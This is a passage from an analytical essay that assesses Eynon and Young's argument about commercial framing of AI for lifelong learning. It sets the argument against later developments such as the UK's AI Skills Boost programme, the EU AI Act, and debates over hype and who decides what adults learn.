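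This explains companies' influence more convincingly than simple lobbying does, because nobody has to force anyone. It also makes it harder to say that the companies' frame won, since they may have taken an academic idea and simplified it. Academics had been building software that adapted to individual learners for decades, and A11 complained that industry made "a lot of noise" about personalisation because it seemed marketable.

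Lifelong learning had only five incoming links, although 12 of the 21 searches were specifically for lifelong, workplace, continuous or adult learning. Davies and colleagues found that people cited lifelong learning as a reason for investing in AI, but that few companies were targeting lifelong learners with products. They suggest that free resources such as YouTube make adults a difficult market, and that governments feel more responsible for the young. Some firms that sell workplace training may have been missed because they don't call it lifelong learning.

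The graph came from the same wider project and the same Google.org grant as Eynon and Young's work, so it is not independent support for their argument. It also fits that argument rather poorly on the point that matters most here. If few companies were interested in adult learners, the commercial frame may have looked dominant mainly because so little else was happening.

### Opinions about power

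The main objection to Eynon and Young's claim is that interviews show what people think, including what they think about power, but not who prevails when groups disagree. Klein and Kleinman's review had criticised SCOT on similar grounds. Researchers who treat design as a negotiation between groups can easily forget that some groups have far more money and authority than others. Eynon and Young quote the review several times to explain the theory, and they write about commercial power, but they don't address this criticism of their method.

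A stronger test of companies' influence would trace how a particular decision was made. Suppose a ministry starts accepting a completed online module as proof that someone can keep accounts. The drafts, minutes and later contracts could show whether a company asked for the change, whether officials had their own reasons for it, and who made money from it.

Eynon and Young partly concede the point by suggesting that future researchers combine interviews with network analysis or follow people over time. The knowledge graph is a step in that direction, but it captures a single moment. Mochizuki, Bruillard and Bryan went further by combining network analysis with a close reading of texts to trace the people and organisations behind UNESCO's guidance on AI in education. Shi and colleagues introduced their study in a June 2026 journal editorial. But guidance from an international body is only distantly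 connected to what a particular adult gets to study.

The spread of chatbots may be better evidence of companies' influence than anything in the interviews. Huge numbers of adults now take their questions to a commercial product that no education ministry commissioned. But this influence over how adults learn came from a product that had little to do with the frame Eynon and Young described. They expected reliable, narrow tools for work to crowd out broader kinds of learning, whereas a general-purpose chatbot will discuss bookkeeping, Bach or local politics.

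### What hype does

Shi and colleagues, who include Eynon, want researchers to ask what hype does as well as whether it is true. They draw on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about the future affect what people do now. A claim that AI will save teachers six weeks of work, for example, can attract investors, give officials a reason to act and make doubters look out of date, whether or not it is accurate. Such promises can bring in money even when the people making them are only half convinced, which helps to explain why company staff could call AI a marketing term and go on using it.

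They also warn critics about "criti-hype", the historian of technology Lee Vinsel's term for accepting a company's claims about what its product can do and then warning about the consequences. For example, somebody who warns that AI tutors are about to replace every adult-education teacher has accepted the company's claim that the tutors are good enough to do so.

The warning about hype is useful, but critics can also dismiss claims that turn out to be true. Anyone who dismissed all talk of capable AI tutors as hype in 2020 would have been wrong within a few years. It is safest to check such claims, as Oreopoulos and Low did when they read what students had typed to Khanmigo. Downes (2026) thought the editorial walked a fine line between making the case for sociology and a routine reading in which everything about AI is bad. That seems about right, since the editorial's questions about who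 benefits from hype are good but leave little room for the possibility that learners do.

Eynon and Young's own prediction may have come close to criti-hype. They expected companies to take control of AI for lifelong learning, but at the time, according to the knowledge graph that Eynon helped build, few companies were trying to sell it to adults.

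## Who should decide what AI for learning is for

Eynon and Young wanted many more people to have a say in AI for lifelong learning, and they thought there was still time. No design had become dominant by 2020, so closure had not happened and people could still change what companies and researchers built. But they thought the need was urgent, and quoted Bijker's point that a technology gathers momentum as people invest in it and becomes harder to redirect.

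As a simpler remedy, some of their interviewees wanted academics, companies and governments to work together more closely. C3's mixed teams and C4's data sharing were two versions of this. P4 was already encouraging "a deeper dialogue between policy and the industry" about issues like whether different products could exchange data.

Eynon and Young agreed that each group could gain from cooperating. Academics could reach more learners, companies could put their data to better use, and governments could push companies towards higher ethical standards. But they thought cooperation might produce more AI for adults without broadening what it was for. In their account, neither academics nor policy makers would offer a strong alternative to the companies' frame.

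Eynon and Young therefore proposed bringing in teachers, adults who already use the internet to learn, and education scholars who criticise personalised learning. Everyone would argue openly about what adult education is for, and governments would invest and regulate accordingly. P5, a policy maker, similarly wanted conversations that included everyone, "not just the experts".

The claim about cooperation is the weakest step in the argument, because the effects of cooperation depend on its terms. If companies had to release unfavourable data as well as favourable data, C4's proposal could let academics show that a popular course teaches very little. Eynon and Young are more convincing when they say that cooperation alone doesn't settle what adults should learn. A mixed team could build an excellent bookkeeping tutor without asking the warehouse supervisor what else she wanted to study.

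The claim that the design is still open also needs updating. A few companies now control the most capable general-purpose models, and teachers and learners have no say over what those companies charge or what they do with users' data. But it has become much easier to make a tutor, as the instructors in the trial across 19 universities did. In 2020, a college teacher who disliked the available tutoring software would have needed programmers to build another. Today she can shape how a chatbot teaches by writing instructions for it in an afternoon.

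### "Thick" democracy

Eynon and Young want AI for learning to support a "thick" democracy, a term they take from the education scholar Michael Apple. Roughly, citizens in a thick democracy take an active part in deciding how they live together, while in a "thin" one they mostly choose from what markets and institutions offer them. People often call education technology democratic because it gives more of the public access to cheap or free courses, but Eynon and Young consider this too narrow.

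Their example is community education in which the participants have a large say. They draw on the philosopher of education Gert Biesta, who argued that adult learning can help people who are already acting together to reflect on what they are doing. Such learners may come to see beyond their immediate interests and realise that their own power depends on other people's. Eynon and Young stress that this is different from training people to participate. It also works only if people can act on what they have learned, so it requires changes outside the classroom.

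A free online bookkeeping course would give the supervisor access to learning. Suppose instead that she and a dozen colleagues meet at the library to work out how the new robots will affect their jobs. They learn to read the company's accounts, ask a chatbot to explain the robot supplier's technical documents, and take a retraining plan to their employer. She may still learn some bookkeeping, but the group has chosen the question, and it could also have decided not to use the chatbot.

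This example is invented because Eynon and Young don't describe what AI would do in such a class. They write only that there is no reason people couldn't redesign AI for these purposes. That is probably true, but they don't consider what such a class would demand of the learner. The supervisor might find a weekly meeting about the future of the warehouse more valuable than a course, or she might not have time for it, in which case retired people and enthusiasts would end up speaking for her.

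### Where the preference comes from

Eynon and Young acknowledge that SCOT gives them no way to decide that one group's frame is better than another's. They then call for a more expansive idea of lifelong learning, which they consider essential to a healthy society. The two statements are compatible, but the second can't follow from the interviews. It rests on views of education that they take from Biesta, Apple and others. Biesta holds that people can efficiently learn things that don't fit their values, so anyone setting a particular aim should also ask what education as a whole is for. Apple contrasts thick and thin democracy, and worries that education serving mainly economic aims leaves existing privileges in place.

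The political theorist Langdon Winner had criticised this gap in the method long before, in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), published in the same journal as Eynon and Young's paper. He argued that social constructivists explained in detail how technologies came about but did not evaluate them, and offered no moral or political principles for judging which technologies people should want. He also complained that they paid little attention to the consequences of technical choices, or to groups whose views were never heard.

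Others took the criticism seriously without giving up on the approach. The philosopher Philip Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, based a critique on an earlier version of it but still recommended constructivist studies to philosophers. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, a reply to Winner, notes that Bijker had begun to work on practical problems. Eynon and Young draw on Bijker's later argument that if many groups shape a technology throughout its life, it makes sense to include more of them in political decisions about it.

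Bijker's argument is a reason to think that participation can change a technology. It doesn't establish what the participants ought to want, and here Eynon and Young's two proposals could conflict. C12 argues that people get the AI they will pay for. Eynon and Young could reasonably reply that markets respond only to the wishes of people with money. But a representative group of adults, with full information and no bills to pay, might still put job skills first. P4's fear that AI would leave less skilled workers further behind is a good reason to do so. Eynon and Young would then have to choose between the learners' decision and their own view of what lifelong learning is for, and they don't say in the paper which they would choose.

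They also don't propose an institution to bring the wider groups together, a procedure for reaching a decision or a budget. Without these, a company can agree that teachers and learners should have a say and carry on as before.

### What the British government did next

In June 2025 the British government announced a programme, now called AI Skills Boost, to train workers in AI skills, and in January 2026 it opened the courses to every adult in the UK. *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* (2026), the press release, gives a target of 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. The complaint made in 2020, that ministers talked about AI and did very little, is therefore out of date.

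The programme teaches people to use AI at work, whereas Eynon and Young mainly asked about AI as a teaching tool. It is still a good test of their wider argument, because somebody had to decide what millions of adults should learn and who should teach it.

In *AI Skills Boost* (2026), Phil Smith, the chair of Skills England, the government's skills agency, names Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies that developed the courses. Skills England checked the courses against its own benchmark, which it wrote with "industry experts". The benchmark also built on a report it had produced with Nisreen Ameen, an academic at Royal Holloway, so companies were not the only influence. techUK, a trade association for technology companies and one of the programme's partners, counted 14 courses at the January launch.

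Smith lists four of the skills in the benchmark:

- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- writing prompts and adjusting the settings of generative AI tools
- reading trends from simple AI dashboards
- automating routine tasks

The shortest course takes under 20 minutes, or less than five minutes for each of these. Anyone who completes a course that meets the benchmark gets a virtual badge to put on a CV. The press release compares the programme's scale with the founding of the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. Beyond scale, the comparison is unflattering to the programme, since Open University students can spend years on a degree in history or physics.

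*AI Skills Boost: explainer* (2026), from the science and technology department, gives a total of 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. A worker who finished five courses is counted five times, so it is hard to tell how many people have taken part. The courses range from introductory lessons to advanced training in data science, and include those that the 11 founding companies gave their own staff. The department won't break the total down by company or course because the figures are commercially sensitive.

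PwC UK, the consulting firm that helped design the programme's website, reported a little over 2,000 registered users in the site's first seven months. Even if each had finished ten courses, that would be only about two per cent of the million. The rest presumably came through the companies' own training sites and workplaces, where people might have taken some of the courses without any government programme.

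The explainer also includes an estimate that the training could be worth more than £7.5 billion a year. This figure assumes that training raises average output per worker, about £77,000 a year, by one per cent, or £770, for 10 million people. The department calls the estimate highly uncertain and promises to monitor the results, but nobody has shown that a short course in writing prompts raises output by that much.

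All this closely fits Eynon and Young's fears about cooperation. Companies that sell AI write the courses on how to use it, help set the standard for those courses, and supply the only completion figures. There are sensible reasons for this arrangement: the companies know their products and can reach many people quickly, and the courses are free. But the government could have required the companies to publish each course's test results and number of learners, and asked workers what they wanted to know.

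### Money and a seat at the table

Public money has followed the announcements. The press release announces £27 million over four years for local technology jobs and training, and Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) covers a June fund to help businesses train staff and adopt AI. In Britain, at least, the policy is no longer "rhetoric" in the sense of having little investment behind it, though the word is still a fair description of the more extravagant forecasts.

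The aims are still mostly economic. Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, introduces a report in which the Learning and Work Institute found that British workers don't yet have the skills to make full use of AI, and estimated the possible productivity gain at up to £80 billion by 2035. Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, describes the remedy as a tax credit for employers who provide training. This could easily get more people trained, but it would leave employers to decide what the training covers.

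A smaller decision comes closer to what Eynon and Young had in mind. According to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI skills* (2026), four projects in the northern English town of Barnsley will share over £800,000 for AI training in everyday workplaces. The projects are local and meant for people whom technology firms rarely think of as customers. Whether they are participatory depends on how much the care workers and builders can change what the projects teach.

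The October 2026 Budget also restored the union learning fund (Chowen, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The original fund paid trade unions to help workers find and take up training, until the government ended it in 2021. Unions have their own interests, but they are among the few organisations that could ask the workers in a warehouse what they want to learn and then negotiate for it.

Workers also have some representation at national level. In January 2026 the government set up a unit to study AI's effects on work, with an expert panel that includes Mike Clancy, the head of the trade union Prospect, alongside academics and a business lobbyist. Clancy wanted the workforce to have "a real voice in the process". But the panel advises on the labour market and has no stated role in choosing the courses. Employers' bodies, including the Institute of Directors, where Young now works, joined AI Skills Boost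 itself as partners.

### Safe products and worthwhile ones

Governments have also begun to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it decides who gets into education or vocational training, or evaluates what learners have achieved. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Some researchers had tried to build tutors that responded to learners' emotions, so the ban directly limits what designers can make.

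In England, the Department for Education has published safety standards for generative AI products in schools and colleges, covering matters such as harmful content and data protection. Participants in the department's *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* had asked for similar safeguards. After hearing new information and debating with one another, they agreed on several conditions: human oversight of the AI, informed permission from parents and pupils for the use of their data, and a uniform standard for tools under strict oversight.

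These sessions show that a government department can consult ordinary people about AI in education and get usable answers. But the answers concern how to use AI safely, and an AI tutor could meet every condition the participants set while teaching only what employers will pay for. A similar group could consider what AI for learning should be for. Skills England could, for example, pay a few dozen workers and adult-education teachers, chosen by lot, to revise its AI benchmark, and publish its reasons for rejecting any of their changes. The group might add how to challenge a decision that an employer's software has made about you, which is at least as useful to a warehouse worker as reading an AI dashboard.

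### Is AI inevitable?

The University of Oxford's *Technological promises and policy visions* describes a research project with the University of Glasgow that offers some support for Eynon and Young's view of policy makers. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers analysed influential British documents on AI in education from government and other organisations. They found that the documents often presented AI in "ostensibly balanced yet largely uncritical ways". Many implied that technological change was inevitable, which left little space for solutions that didn't involve technology.

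The British Educational Research Association paid for this project, so it doesn't share the earlier work's Google.org funding, although Eynon belongs to the same Oxford department. An analysis of language can't show what officials decided or why, but the pattern is easy to recognise. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, included the line "Change is inevitable, but the consequences of change are not" in her statement announcing the expanded training programme.

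Two months earlier, in *Digital literacy on the curriculum is an opportunity*, Eynon (2025) had argued against that kind of inevitability. A review of England's school curriculum had recommended more teaching of digital skills, and Eynon wanted pupils to learn that people make AI and can change it. She wanted them to study who profits from it and how it harms the environment, design things that their school or neighbourhood needs, and feel free to refuse to use it. She also wanted teachers, academics and charities to help shape the new curriculum, because commercial voices had "been too prominent" in the past.

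Kendall and Eynon may disagree less than it seems, since Kendall also thought people could affect what happens, but they would teach different things. The national benchmark covers the risks of AI so that workers can use it responsibly, while Eynon would have pupils ask whether anyone should use it for a particular purpose at all. Eynon also warned that teaching people to spot AI's mistakes can shift responsibility from companies to users, and wanted stronger regulation as well.

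This is good advice, but it has two difficulties. Eynon's own research in English secondary schools found that many pupils struggled with word processing, managing files and sending emails, and a school with one computing lesson a week may not get much further than these skills. The suggested topics are also mostly about harm. A pupil who is going to shape AI also needs to know what it does well, and when an AI tutor helps people learn rather than doing the work for them.

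### When the decision comes first

*Critiquing AI in Education* (2025), an editorial from Oxford's education department in the journal *Postdigital Science and Education*, asks whether critique has become impotent, a more awkward problem for anyone who hopes that a better-informed public will change things. Newspapers now regularly cover the water that data centres use, the treatment of people who label training data, and the risks of chatbots to children. Yet universities have joined a $50 million partnership with OpenAI, and UNESCO has published a framework of AI skills for students. These initiatives all use the language of responsibility, but their organisers committed to AI before much discussion of whether education needed it.

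The British training programme followed a similar order. Ministers and companies had committed to training people on a huge scale seven months before the government set up the panel that included a trade unionist. The European ban on inferring emotions is a counterexample. There, worry about harm did stop companies from selling a product, because lawmakers had the power to forbid it.

*Critiquing AI in Education* gives another explanation for why AI seems inevitable, which is that it fits the education people already have. If a society thinks of learning as a convenience that individuals buy for themselves, a chatbot subscription looks like the natural next step. The author therefore wants critics to examine education as closely as they examine the technology, and warns that blaming everything on technology can lead to simple bans and a nostalgic idea of school.

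This applies even more to adults. Biesta was already complaining in 2006, long before people could learn from chatbots, that lifelong learning had lost its democratic purpose. Giving learners a say over AI products would not solve most of that problem. Whether the supervisor can take an evening class in local history, or join a group that debates the future of the warehouse, depends much more on what her council and union can pay for than on how an AI tutor is designed.
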